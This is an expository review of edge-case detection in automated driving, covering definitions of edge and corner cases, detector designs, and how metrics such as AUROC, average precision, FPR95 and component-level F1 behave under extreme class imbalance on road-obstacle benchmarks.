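# Evaluating edge-case detection for automated driving: metrics, benchmarks and their limits

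## What is an edge case, and what does a detector do with it?

An edge case in automated driving is a rare or new situation that needs specific attention from a vehicle's designers because a full fleet will meet it often enough to matter. A bear in a residential street can be an edge case, as can a type of road sign found in only one town. Edge-case detection is the automatic search for such situations, either in live sensor data while the vehicle drives or in recordings. Engineers need it because much of the vehicle's software learns from recorded driving, most of which shows routine traffic, and it is hard to predict how the software will behave outside that routine.

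Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) survey a wide range of detection methods in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, the current version of which appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems* in 2026. The survey covers detectors for perception (working out what surrounds the vehicle), detectors for trajectories (how the vehicle and other road users move) and methods that start from expert knowledge. It also reviews how researchers have tested all of these; their metrics vary from one study to the next.

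### Edge cases, corner cases and anomalies

The survey's definition of an edge case goes back to *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019), which defines rarity relative to a whole fleet. If a situation occurs once in ten million kilometres, a private driver who covers 15,000 kilometres a year would drive for more than 600 years, on average, before meeting it. A fleet of 10,000 robotaxis, each covering 100,000 kilometres a year, would meet it about a hundred times a year. There is no agreed threshold for "rare", and ISO 21448, the standard that deals with unknown hazardous scenarios, does not set one.

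Under this definition, a situation stops being an edge case once engineers have identified it and designed for it, so any collection of edge cases becomes outdated as vehicles improve. Koopman and colleagues also warn that the list of edge cases may be practically endless, in which case fixing even a large number of them one by one would hardly improve safety.

*A Systematic Approach Towards the Definition of the Terms Edge Case* (Vater, Sonntag and colleagues, 2023) adds novelty and a condition meant to separate edge cases from corner cases. E-scooters, for example, soon became common in cities, but they were new to vehicles designed before their arrival, which had no provision for them. Under the second condition, an edge case is "a boundary case of one parameter", such as exceptionally low visibility, while a corner case arises when several ordinary conditions coincide, such as moderate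 rain, a curve, dense traffic and sudden braking.

That distinction is not settled. Koopman and colleagues also define a corner case as a combination of normal conditions, but they count it as an edge case too if it is infrequent and affects the system in a new way. The British Standards Institution's *Edge case* (2022) describes a corner case as a combination of parameter values that are each rare, which would exclude the moderate rain. A European workshop concluded that work on common terminology had to continue (ARCADE, 2021). Many researchers ignore the difference. Sonntag, Vater and colleagues use "edge case" for both in *Detecting Edge Cases from Trajectory Datasets Using Deep Learning Based Outlier Detection*, although three of them had helped to propose the distinction. Rahmani and colleagues include studies of either kind.

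A more consequential disagreement is whether an edge case must be rare. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman now counts anything under-represented in a vehicle's training data as an edge case, however common it is on the street. Although yellow raincoats are not rare, Koopman's team once found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. If this view is right, two vehicles on the same road can have different edge cases, so no dataset can provide edge-case labels that hold for every vehicle. Sonntag and colleagues encounter the same difficulty in practice, because automatically checking whether a situation is an edge case would require the actual driving system, which researchers often do not have.

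An anomaly is data that deviates from what is expected, whether or not the deviation has any bearing on driving. Rahmani and colleagues give the example of an unusual object far from the drivable area, which is not an edge case because it poses no challenge to the vehicle. Ordinary conditions, such as high speed, low visibility and a sharp turn, can also be an edge case when they occur together. Koopman's example combines a person, a pole and a stop sign, all of which appear in any decent training set. The sign is on the pole, and the person has a hand on it. If the pole stands in the ground, the vehicle stops, lets the person cross and drives on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the vehicle has to wait until the worker turns the sign round.

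The literature often doesn't distinguish anomalies from edge cases. *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner) treats "anomaly" and "corner case" as synonyms. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) arranges corner cases in levels by how hard they should be to detect. The levels run from dead camera pixels, through changes of location or weather, unknown objects and odd scenes, to whole scenarios, such as a person stepping out from behind a parked trailer. Its examples include a rush-hour traffic jam and a car parked on the sidewalk, which few drivers would call rare. The distinction matters because most detectors that learn from data measure some kind of deviation, so they find anomalies, and somebody still has to decide which of those are edge cases.

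### Three kinds of detector

Detectors of unknown objects usually start from semantic segmentation, in which a neural network assigns a class to every pixel of a camera image. Many of these networks are trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from German and nearby cities, whose standard evaluation uses 19 classes: road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic light, traffic sign, vegetation, terrain, sky, person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle. An ordinary network can assign only these 19 classes. Since none of them covers a sofa, the network mislabels the pixels of a sofa on the road.

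Vojir and colleagues' JSR-Net adds a detector for such cases to an already trained segmentation network. According to Bogdoll and colleagues, one module reconstructs the image from the network's internal features, and is trained to reproduce the road faithfully and everything else poorly. Comparing the reconstruction with the original gives an error for each pixel, which a second module combines with the network's class outputs into an anomaly score. The developers had no photographs of every conceivable obstacle, so they placed patches of noise or pieces of the image at random positions on the road and labelled those as anomalous. Rahmani and colleagues point out that all reconstruction methods assume unfamiliar things will be reconstructed poorly, and that this assumption remains unproven.

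LiDAR requires a different procedure. A LiDAR sensor measures distances with laser pulses and returns a three-dimensional cloud of points, with no colours and far less detail than a photograph. OSIS, by Wong and colleagues, works on a bird's-eye view of this cloud. It assigns a point to a known class if the point lies close enough to a learned prototype of that class, then groups the leftover points into objects without a class name.

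Other detectors look for unusual traffic behaviour, where every object may be an ordinary car but the movement is odd. Sonntag and colleagues used exiD, a dataset of about 16 hours of drone footage from seven entrances and exits on German motorways. They randomly selected 50,000 vehicle tracks and cut them into roughly 100,000 segments of at most ten seconds. For each moment in a segment, one network compresses the lane markings, the vehicle's own speed and the positions and movements of other vehicles within 50 metres into 64 numbers. Another network turns the sequence into a single vector for the whole segment. Training moves the vectors for the same type of manoeuvre closer together, so a segment whose vector is far from all others is probably unusual. The anomaly score is the distance to the *k*-th nearest neighbour. The *n* segments with the highest scores are only candidates for edge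 cases, because a segment can differ from the others in ways that don't matter to vehicle developers.

A detector can use expert knowledge instead of a learned notion of normality. In *Towards Runtime Detection of Novel Traffic Situations*, Saxena, Grundt and colleagues have experts write a catalogue of known situations as logical formulas. While the vehicle drives, software checks the current situation against the catalogue. If the situation satisfies none of the formulas, it counts as novel, and the vehicle records its sensor data until a known situation returns. In a simulated trial on a two-lane highway, the catalogue began empty, so every situation was novel. The researchers then added three descriptions, including one for a vehicle in the right lane with no other car in range.

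A person can read such a formula and see why the monitor produced its result, which is seldom possible with a neural network. However, anything the experts leave out of their description cannot affect the result. The trial's model of the world contained only lanes and cars, so a mattress lying in an otherwise empty right lane would have counted as a known situation.

### From a score to an alarm

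The catalogue monitor outputs yes or no. Most detectors instead output an anomaly score for each pixel, point, object or clip, with higher scores for more unusual ones. An engineer chooses a threshold, and the detector raises an alarm wherever the score exceeds it. Taking the *n* highest scores, as Sonntag and colleagues do, sets the threshold indirectly. It also fixes the number of alarms in advance, so even a recording with no edge cases would yield *n* candidates.

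Evaluators count a detector's errors by comparing its alarms with ground truth, the labels they take as correct. In a made-up example, a detector checks 10,000 short driving clips, 100 of which contain an edge case.

| | Clip contains an edge case | Clip contains none |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 80 true positives | 120 false positives |
| **No alarm** | 20 false negatives | 9,780 true negatives |

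A true positive is a justified alarm and a false positive a needless one. A false negative is a miss, and a true negative is a normal clip that the detector correctly passes over. Three ratios follow from the four counts:

- Recall is the share of real cases that the detector finds: 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are real cases: 80 / (80 + 120) = 40%.
- The false positive rate is the share of normal clips that set off an alarm: 120 / (120 + 9,780) = 1.2%.

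The last two measures can give opposite impressions of the same detector. Only about one normal clip in eighty sets off an alarm, but more than half of all alarms are false because normal clips outnumber edge cases by 99 to 1.

Moving the threshold changes all three ratios. With a stricter setting, the same detector might find 50 of the 100 edge cases and raise only ten false alarms. Precision would rise to 83% and the false positive rate would fall to 0.1%, but the detector would miss half of the edge cases. The better setting depends on what happens after an alarm.

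### On the vehicle and on recorded data

A detector can serve as a warning system on the vehicle. An alarm may lead the vehicle to slow down or to call a remote assistant, a person employed by robotaxi companies to help with situations the software cannot resolve. A false alarm means braking unnecessarily, which annoys passengers and disturbs the traffic behind. If the detector misses an edge case, the vehicle carries on as though the situation were normal. Koopman considers the problem of requesting help in time far from solved, since machine learning tends to be over-confident in exactly these situations.

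Speed adds to the difficulty. Bogdoll and colleagues generally count a method as fit for use on the vehicle if it processes more than ten images a second. At ten images a second, a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour moves almost three metres between images. The detector also processes 36,000 images an hour, so if the 1.2% from the table applied to single images, it would produce over 400 false alarms an hour, though many of them might come from consecutive images.

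The same detector could be much more useful on recorded data. Breitenstein and colleagues describe using it to select training data and relevant test data from large collections. Companies already do this. Tech Brew (2026) reports that the driverless-car company Motional has replaced manual searches with a machine-learning system that draws on audio, video and LiDAR. In the invented example, an engineer would watch 200 clips instead of 10,000 and find 80 of the 100 edge cases. The 120 false alarms would take some working time but endanger nobody. The analysis can also run slowly and use the whole clip, including what happened after the moment in question. Misses do little immediate harm but are harder to notice. The 20 overlooked clips stay out of the training and test data, so a vehicle that cannot handle those situations may still pass its tests.

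Saxena and colleagues' catalogue monitor runs on the vehicle, but its alarm only starts a recording. A vehicle with cameras, radar and LiDAR produces about five gigabytes of data a second, or 18 terabytes an hour, so the researchers want to store only what is new. A false alarm therefore wastes storage space. If the monitor mistakes a new situation for a known one, the situation is not recorded. This makes a miss more serious than in an archive, where a better detector can search the same data again later.

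## What do the standard scores measure when almost every pixel is normal?

In the invented example with 10,000 clips, one clip in a hundred contained an edge case. The imbalance is usually greater for detectors that score every pixel of an image. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) presents RoadObstacle21, a set of photographs with obstacles on the road. The obstacles take up 0.12% of the pixels and the road around them 39.08%. The rest, such as sky and buildings, is labelled void and does not count in the evaluation.

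An image of two million pixels with these proportions contains 2,400 obstacle pixels and 781,600 normal road pixels. Suppose a detector finds 95% of the obstacle pixels and wrongly flags 1% of the normal ones. It then flags 2,280 pixels correctly and 7,816 falsely. Its precision, the share of flagged pixels that are obstacles, is 2,280 / (2,280 + 7,816), or about 23%.

The general relation, with π for the share of abnormal pixels among those that count, is:

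precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

In RoadObstacle21, π is 0.12 / (0.12 + 39.08), or 0.31%. For half of the flagged pixels to be correct at 95% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.29%.

### AUROC, average precision and FPR95

These figures hold for one threshold. Researchers often want to compare detectors before anybody has chosen one, so they calculate recall, precision and the false positive rate at every possible threshold and condense the results into a few standard scores:

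- AUROC = ∫ recall d(false positive rate). This is the area under the "receiver operating characteristic" curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate.
- Average precision (AP) = ∫ precision d(recall), the area under the curve of precision against recall. One way to calculate it is to sort all pixels from the highest score to the lowest, note the precision at each abnormal pixel and take the mean.
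- FPR95 = the false positive rate at the highest threshold that gives a recall of at least 95%.

AUROC is the probability that an abnormal example gets a higher score than a normal one, as *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) explains. This probability doesn't depend on how many normal pixels there are for each abnormal pixel, so AUROC doesn't show how many alarms are false. AP does depend on that ratio, and it is high only if the pixels with the highest scores are mostly abnormal.

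FPR95 describes a single point on the curve. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) lowers the threshold until the detector finds 95% of the obstacle pixels, then measures the false positive rate. The result doesn't depend on how well the detector does at stricter thresholds or on whether it can find the remaining 5% of obstacle pixels, which could include all of the smallest obstacles.

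AP and FPR95 can rank detectors in opposite orders. Chan and colleagues tested two methods that compare a photograph with an artificial reconstruction of it. On RoadObstacle21, "road inpainting" had a better AP than "image resynthesis", 52.6% against 37.2%, but a worse FPR95, 47.1% against 4.7%. The pixels that road inpainting ranked highest were more often real obstacles, but it gave some obstacle pixels such low scores that finding 95% of them meant wrongly flagging almost half of the normal road pixels.

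*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), includes a more extreme case. On LostAndFound, another dataset of road obstacles, one of the 16 methods listed had the second-best AP, 83.7%, but an FPR95 of 100%. More than 5% of the obstacle pixels must have scored no higher than the lowest-scoring road pixel.

Even with a low FPR95, most of the pixels a method flags can be false. In the two-million-pixel image, image resynthesis's FPR95 of 4.7% would mean about 36,700 false pixels and 2,280 correct ones, a precision of 6%. The best FPR95 on RoadObstacle21 in Shoeb and colleagues' survey, 0.08%, would mean about 625 false pixels and a precision of 78%.

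The meaning of "FPR at 95% TPR" also depends on which class counts as positive. Driving papers customarily count abnormal pixels as positive, as *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) notes. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), an influential paper on whole images, counts familiar images as positive. Its "FPR at 95% TPR" is the share of unfamiliar images that pass as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. On roads, that would be the share of obstacle pixels missed when 5% of normal road pixels are flagged as abnormal. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both conventions in the literature, as well as papers that don't state which one they use. The choice also changes AP, but not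 AUROC.

### What random guessing scores

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what a useless detector would get. Suppose a detector gives every pixel a random number. At any threshold, it flags the same share *q* of the abnormal pixels and of the normal ones. Recall and the false positive rate are then both *q*, so the ROC curve is a straight diagonal and the area under it is 50%. Precision follows from the formula above:

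precision = π × *q* / (π × *q* + (1 − π) × *q*) = π

The *q* cancels out, so precision equals π at every threshold, and AP is therefore also π. FPR95 is 95%, because a random detector has to flag 95% of all pixels to find 95% of the abnormal ones.

A random detector has an AUROC of 50% on every dataset, but its AP varies with the data. The table uses the pixel shares that Chan and colleagues list for six datasets. Its last column shows the precision of a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

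| Dataset | Abnormal pixels | Normal pixels that count | AP of random guessing | Precision at 95% recall, 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 13.83% | 82.17% | 14.4% | 94% |
| BDD-Anomaly | 0.83% | 81.28% | 1.0% | 49% |
| LostAndFound test | 0.12% | 15.31% | 0.8% | 43% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 0.12% | 39.08% | 0.3% | 23% |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound validation | 0.23% | 81.13% | 0.3% | 21% |
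| LiDAR-guided Small Obstacle | 0.07% | 36.09% | 0.2% | 16% |

AP values from different datasets therefore cannot be compared directly. The simplest method that Chan and colleagues tested treats a pixel as suspicious if the segmentation network is unsure of its class. Its AP was 28.0% on RoadAnomaly21, about twice what guessing would give, and 15.7% on RoadObstacle21, about fifty times what guessing would give. Its FPR95, which should be low, was 72.0% on RoadAnomaly21 and 16.6% on RoadObstacle21, so the method did better on RoadObstacle21 by this metric.

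### Why benchmarks rank by average precision

*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019) calls ROC-based metrics unsuitable for unbalanced data. It ranks detectors by AP and also reports FPR95 because false positives at high recall matter for safety. Chan and colleagues made the same choice two years later, and *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) describes AP and FPR95 as the primary metrics of the standard driving benchmarks.

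On BDD-Anomaly, which treats motorcycles, bicycles and trains as unknown objects, the best method in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection* had an AUROC of 92.6% but an AP of 5.4%. Another method, based on reconstructing the image, had an AUROC of 64.0%, which is better than guessing, but an AP of 0.7%, which is below the 1.0% in the table. It ranked abnormal pixels somewhat above normal ones overall, but the pixels at the very top of its ranking were nearly all normal.

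A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless at every threshold a vehicle could use. A detector that gives its highest scores to 1% of the normal pixels and its next highest to all the obstacle pixels has an AUROC of 99% and an FPR95 of 1%. On RoadObstacle21, however, it would flag 7,816 road pixels in the two-million-pixel image before it reached the first obstacle pixel, and its AP would be about 13%. The AUROC stays high because false positive rates between 0 and 1% make up only a hundredth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, so the detector's performance in that range can change its AUROC by at most one percentage point. FPR95 doesn't reveal the problem either, because it also divides the false positives by the huge number of normal pixels.

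*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing metrics for image analysis, recommends AP over AUROC when one class is rare, because a high AP still ensures high precision, while AUROC is insensitive to it.

Some benchmarks now omit AUROC. *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (Sodano, Magistri and colleagues, 2024) introduces a driving benchmark, PANIC, that omits it for a different reason: two models with the same AUROC may differ greatly in how clearly they separate familiar from unfamiliar data. That is true, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, whom the paper cites for this point, make the same criticism of AP, which PANIC keeps. AUROC, AP and FPR95 all depend only on the order of the scores. If every abnormal pixel scores 0.51 and every normal one 0.50, all three are perfect, although a tiny change in the scores could ruin the result.

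### The case for AUROC

The main argument for AUROC is that it does not change with the share of abnormal cases. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for software agents that learn by trial and error, therefore uses it as the main score and the area under the precision-recall curve as a secondary one. The same argument applies to road images. If a benchmark's organisers crop their photographs more tightly around the road, π rises and so does AP, even if the detector separates obstacles from road just as well as before.

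McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, go further and reject the idea that imbalance is a reason to prefer AP. They found 424 papers that state this preference, 167 of them without any citation. Their own argument starts from two formulas, in which *t* is the score of a randomly chosen abnormal pixel and "flagged" is the share of all pixels that score higher than *t*:

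- AUROC = 1 − mean of [false positive rate at *t*]
- AP = 1 − (1 − π) × mean of [false positive rate at *t* / flagged at *t*]

Apart from the constant π, AP and AUROC differ only in the division by "flagged". This number is small at strict thresholds, so AP weighs false positives more heavily there, while AUROC weighs them equally at every threshold.

For example, suppose a detector ranks six pixels, from most to least suspicious, as normal, abnormal, normal, abnormal, normal, normal. AUROC is 5/8, or 62.5%, because the detector orders five of the eight abnormal–normal pairs correctly. AP is 50%. In two places, a normal pixel ranks directly above an abnormal one. Swapping the first and second pixels raises both scores to 75%. Swapping the third and fourth instead also raises AUROC to 75%, but raises AP only to 58%.

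McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AP should depend on which mistakes are worse. They recommend AUROC if misses are worse than false alarms, as in cancer screening, or if nobody yet knows how bad each mistake is. They recommend AP if false alarms are worse, as in choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests. They also point out that a "misleadingly high" AUROC is not a problem when comparing models, since only the differences between models matter.

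McDermott and colleagues' reasoning favours AP for a search through recorded driving, because an engineer looks at the top of the list and stops when time runs out. It seems to favour AUROC for a warning system on the vehicle, since a missed obstacle can kill somebody. But in medical screening, a clinic can send a patient with a doubtful result for a second test. Extra recall doesn't help a car that already flags 5% of the road surface in every image, and most of the area that AUROC measures lies above that false-positive rate. Preferring AP in driving benchmarks is therefore defensible, but the better reason is that a vehicle can tolerate few false alarms. McDermott and colleagues don't object to reporting both scores.

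### Pooling all pixels or averaging images

Evaluators can calculate each of these scores once over the pooled pixels of the whole test set, or calculate it for each image and take the mean. Shoeb and colleagues pool the pixels to reduce the influence of variation between images. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection* averages over images because the predictions for all pixels would not fit into memory. BDD-Anomaly has 810 test images of 720 by 1,280 pixels, which makes almost 750 million predictions.

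The choice can reverse a ranking. In this made-up example, two detectors score two images. Each image has four pixels, one showing an obstacle and three showing road.

| | Image 1, obstacle | Image 1, road | Image 2, obstacle | Image 2, road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector A** | 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 |
| **Detector B** | 0.8 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.75, 0.25, 0.15 |

Detector A ranks the obstacle first in both images, so its AP is 100% in each. Detector B ranks it first in one image and second in the other, so its AP is 100% in one and 50% in the other. Averaged per image, A scores 100% and B scores 75%.

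If all eight pixels go into one list, A's obstacles come first and fifth. Precision at these places is 1/1 and 2/5, so AP is 70%. B's obstacles come first and third, with precision 1/1 and 2/3, so its AP is 83% and B now scores higher than A.

Detector A's scores are on different scales in the two images, as might happen if one were taken in daylight and the other at night. A threshold low enough to catch the obstacle in the first image would flag every road pixel in the second. A vehicle normally has to apply one threshold in all conditions, so pooling better reflects how it would use the detector.

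When pixels are pooled across images, images with large anomalies dominate recall because they contribute more abnormal pixels. In RoadAnomaly21, anomalous objects range from 0.5% to 40% of the image, so one object at the upper end counts as much as 80 at the lower end. Averaging over images gives each image the same weight, but recall and AP are undefined for images with no anomalies. The average would therefore leave out false alarms on empty roads, even though vehicles mostly drive on such roads.

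### Proposed replacements

Several researchers have tried to improve on the standard scores. One group of proposals measures how far apart the normal and abnormal scores are, which AUROC, AP and FPR95 cannot do. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It assumes scores between 0 and 1, and averages the false positive rate and the false negative rate (the share of abnormal cases missed) over all thresholds in that range:

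AUTC = ½ × ∫ (false positive rate + false negative rate) d(threshold)

A lower AUTC is better. A perfect detector, which gives 0 to everything normal and 1 to everything abnormal, has an AUTC of 0, and a random one has 0.5. The researchers compared the metrics directly, but not on driving data. They trained two detectors on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested them on images from other collections. On one of these collections, the first detector had the better AUROC (99.1% against 97.4%) but the worse AUTC (33.6% against 26.4%).

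A developer could improve AUTC without detecting anything better, because squaring all the scores changes AUTC but not the standard scores. AUTC also penalises scores near the middle even when a case is doubtful, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge.

Zhang and Du (2026), in *Bounded AUKS*, propose a measure derived from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Their basic version, AUKS, is the area of recall minus the false positive rate over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Since recall is 1 minus the false negative rate, AUKS equals 1 − 2 × AUTC and ranks detectors in the same order, although Zhang and Du present it as filling a gap in the literature. Their tests therefore also count against AUTC. On MVTec AD, a set of photographs of defective industrial products, the detector ranked first by AUKS was sixth by AUROC. Zhang and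 Du found that the AUKS rankings poorly matched how good the detectors' output looked, which they attribute to thresholds at which a detector flags nearly everything or nearly nothing.

The bounded version leaves those thresholds out:

Bounded AUKS = mean of (recall − false positive rate) for thresholds between a lower and an upper bound

Both bounds come from the scores of normal pixels alone. The lower bound is the median plus twice the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. The upper bound is the score that an estimated 1% of normal pixels exceed. On pictures of cashew nuts from VisA, a second industrial collection, three detectors had AUROCs between 95.1% and 95.4%. Their bounded AUKS ranged from 0.70 to 0.79, and the detector with the cleanest outlines scored highest, although it had the lowest AUROC. This result is encouraging, but the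 case for the new measure rests largely on such visual comparisons of selected examples.

Zhang and Du report no tests on driving data, and their default settings would be poorly suited to RoadObstacle21. If at least 1% of normal pixels exceed each threshold in the range, the two-million-pixel image has at least 7,816 false positives at every threshold, and precision could not rise above 23.5% even with perfect recall. A stricter upper bound would solve this, but in the industrial tests recall fell sharply when the bounds were very strict.

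Bertoldo, Ameln and colleagues (2024), in *AUPIMO*, chose a much stricter range. Their score is the average recall at thresholds that flag between 0.001% and 0.01% of the pixels in normal images. It ignores thresholds with many false alarms, and because it scores each abnormal image separately, a few bad failures remain visible. On a road image with 784,000 evaluated pixels, the range would correspond to about 8 to 78 falsely flagged pixels. The best FPR95 in Shoeb and colleagues' survey, 0.08%, is eight times the upper limit. The AUPIMO tests covered 27 industrial datasets and no road scenes. The score also needs images without anomalies, which RoadAnomaly21 doesn't contain.

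*Towards Accurate Unified Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) makes a simpler suggestion, which is to report AP and the Dice coefficient alongside AUROC. Dice is 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives). It leaves out true negatives, so the large number of normal pixels can't inflate the score. The detector at the start of this section, with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, would score about 36%. Unlike AP, Dice requires choosing a threshold. The experiments again used MVTec AD and VisA.

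Driving researchers have mostly kept AP and FPR95, but changed what they apply them to or which other scores they report. Chan and colleagues added scores that count connected components instead of pixels, so that large obstacles no longer dominate. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* questions the practice of scoring only the road, because it hides false alarms on buildings, vegetation and sky that would occur in use. The paper therefore evaluates its detector on LostAndFound both with the usual region of interest and on the full image. Based on the pixel shares in the table above, scoring the full image would lower the AP of random guessing from 0.8% to 0.12%. For a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate in both cases, precision would fall from 43% to about 10%.

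## How are found and missed objects counted, and who sets the alarm threshold?

Suppose a road photograph shows a mattress covering 10,000 pixels and, further ahead, a brick covering 100. A detector that flags the whole mattress but none of the brick has a pixel recall of 99%. Its average precision and FPR95 can also be excellent, because neither score depends on which object a pixel belongs to.

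The obstacles in RoadObstacle21 differ even more in size, from 18 to 77,435 pixels. Size in the image is a poor guide to danger, because an object twice as far away covers about a quarter as many pixels, and a fast vehicle must detect an obstacle while it is still distant.

Chan and colleagues sorted the obstacles into eight groups by size and counted those on which a detector flagged no pixels. The detectors completely missed many more small obstacles than large ones. The SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark, which includes RoadObstacle21 and RoadAnomaly21, therefore also scores detectors by component.

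### Measuring overlap

A component is a group of pixels that have the same label and are connected at their sides or corners. Components only approximate objects. Two crates that touch in the image form one component, and a lamp post in front of a cow can split the cow into two components.

The benchmark's software applies a threshold to the detector's anomaly scores to get the predicted components, then measures how well they overlap with the true components from the labels.

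The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU). It is the number of pixels that a true and a predicted component share, divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. IoU works badly when one prediction covers two neighbouring objects. For example, suppose two objects of 100 pixels each lie in a single row of pixels, with two pixels of road between them. The detector flags all 202 pixels as one component. For either object:

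IoU = 100 / 202 = 0.50

Each object seems to be only half detected, although the detector flagged all of its pixels and only two pixels of road. The benchmark uses an adjusted version, sIoU, which leaves the pixels of other true components out of the union:

sIoU = |*k* ∩ *P*| / |(*k* ∪ *P*) \ *A*|

Here *k* is the true component, *P* contains all predicted components that overlap with it, and *A* contains the pixels of all other true components. The backslash means "without". For either object in the example:

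sIoU = 100 / (202 − 100) = 0.98

Since *P* can contain several predicted components, sIoU also doesn't penalize fragmented detections. If a detector flags a 100-pixel obstacle in two separate pieces of 45 pixels each, each piece has an IoU of 0.45, but the obstacle's sIoU is 0.90.

Chan and colleagues made the adjustment because a self-driving vehicle, in their view, needs the location of anomalous regions more than their number. That reasoning works for braking or steering around something but is weaker for two dogs that may run in different directions. *OoDIS* (2024) scores anomalous objects individually.

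A false alarm on an empty stretch of road has no true component, so sIoU can't register it. The benchmark therefore also calculates a "positive predictive value" (PPV) for each predicted component:

PPV = pixels of the predicted component that lie on true anomalies / all pixels of the predicted component

The 202-pixel prediction has a PPV of 200 / 202, or 0.99. A false alarm on an empty road has a PPV of 0.

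### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

To turn these overlaps into counts, the benchmark needs an overlap limit, τ. A true component counts as found if its sIoU is above τ, and as missed otherwise. A predicted component counts as a false alarm if its PPV is τ or lower. The counts go into the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + missed + false alarms)

This is the same formula as the Dice coefficient, but with components instead of pixels.

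The best detector in Chan and colleagues' original comparison was "maximized entropy". Its developers trained a segmentation network to be as unsure as possible about objects from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. RoadObstacle21 has 388 true components. At an overlap limit of 0.50, the detector missed 177 of them, found the other 211 and raised 158 false alarms:

F1 = 2 × 211 / (2 × 211 + 177 + 158) = 422 / 757 = 55.7%

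No overlap limit is obviously correct, so the benchmark repeats the count at eleven limits, from 0.25 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05, and averages the F1 scores. For maximized entropy, the mean F1 is 54.2%. The table shows three of the eleven counts.

| Overlap limit | Missed obstacles | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 136 | 151 | 63.7% |
| 0.50 | 177 | 158 | 55.7% |
| 0.75 | 247 | 174 | 40.1% |

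The detector's average precision on the same images is 85.1%, which does not show that it misses almost half of the obstacles at the middle limit. The detector also raises about one false alarm for every two photographs.

However, 111 of the obstacles missed at the strictest limit count as found at the loosest, because the detector detected them but outlined them poorly. Suppose a 100-pixel obstacle lies inside a predicted component of 300 pixels. Both sIoU and PPV are 0.33. At limits of 0.25 and 0.30, the obstacle counts as found and F1 is 100%. At the other nine limits, the benchmark counts one miss and one false alarm, so F1 is 0. The mean F1 is 18%, although a vehicle would have braked for the right spot.

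F1 also gives a miss the same weight as a false alarm. On LostAndFound, with 1,709 obstacles and an overlap limit of 0.50, road inpainting had an F1 of 57.9% and SynBoost, another method based on reconstructing the image, had 57.3%. Road inpainting missed 749 obstacles and raised 646 false alarms, while SynBoost missed 930 and raised 230. These separate counts are more useful than F1 for choosing between the methods, because a developer who worries most about collisions would prefer road inpainting and one who worries most about needless braking would prefer SynBoost.

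Counting false alarms is still necessary. Learned embedding density flags image features that are improbable given the training data. At the loosest limit, it found 243 of the 388 obstacles in RoadObstacle21, almost as many as maximized entropy. It also raised 10,972 false alarms, about 34 per photograph, and its mean F1 is 2.4%.

### Why pixel and component scores disagree

Shoeb and colleagues' survey lists both types of score for two detectors, UEM and LR. On RoadObstacle21, UEM has the higher average precision but little more than half of LR's mean F1. In the table, sIoU is the mean over all true components, and PPV is the mean over all predicted ones.

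| | AP | FPR95 | sIoU | PPV | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UEM, RoadObstacle21** | 94.38% | 0.10% | 57.90% | 41.20% | 43.30% |
| **LR, RoadObstacle21** | 92.00% | 0.20% | 62.90% | 81.90% | 78.40% |
| **UEM, LostAndFound** | 81.04% | 1.45% | 39.49% | 55.77% | 46.54% |
| **LR, LostAndFound** | 83.70% | 100.00% | 49.70% | 95.90% | 72.60% |

LR, the method from the previous section with an FPR95 of 100% on LostAndFound, still has the best mean F1 in the survey on both datasets.

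*A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects* (Nayal, Shoeb and Güney, 2024) describes UEM, which adds a small module to an already trained segmentation network and scores each pixel separately. The module learns from street scenes with COCO objects pasted in. A pixel's score rises if the pixel resembles the pasted objects, and falls if it resembles the normal scenes or if the original network clearly recognises a known class.

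Applying a threshold to such scores can flag one pixel but not its neighbour, which leaves holes in obstacles and specks on the road. Ten specks of 60 pixels each would be ten false alarms, but in the two-million-pixel image from the previous section they would make up less than 0.08% of the normal road pixels. A detector can therefore have a very low FPR95 and still raise several false alarms per image.

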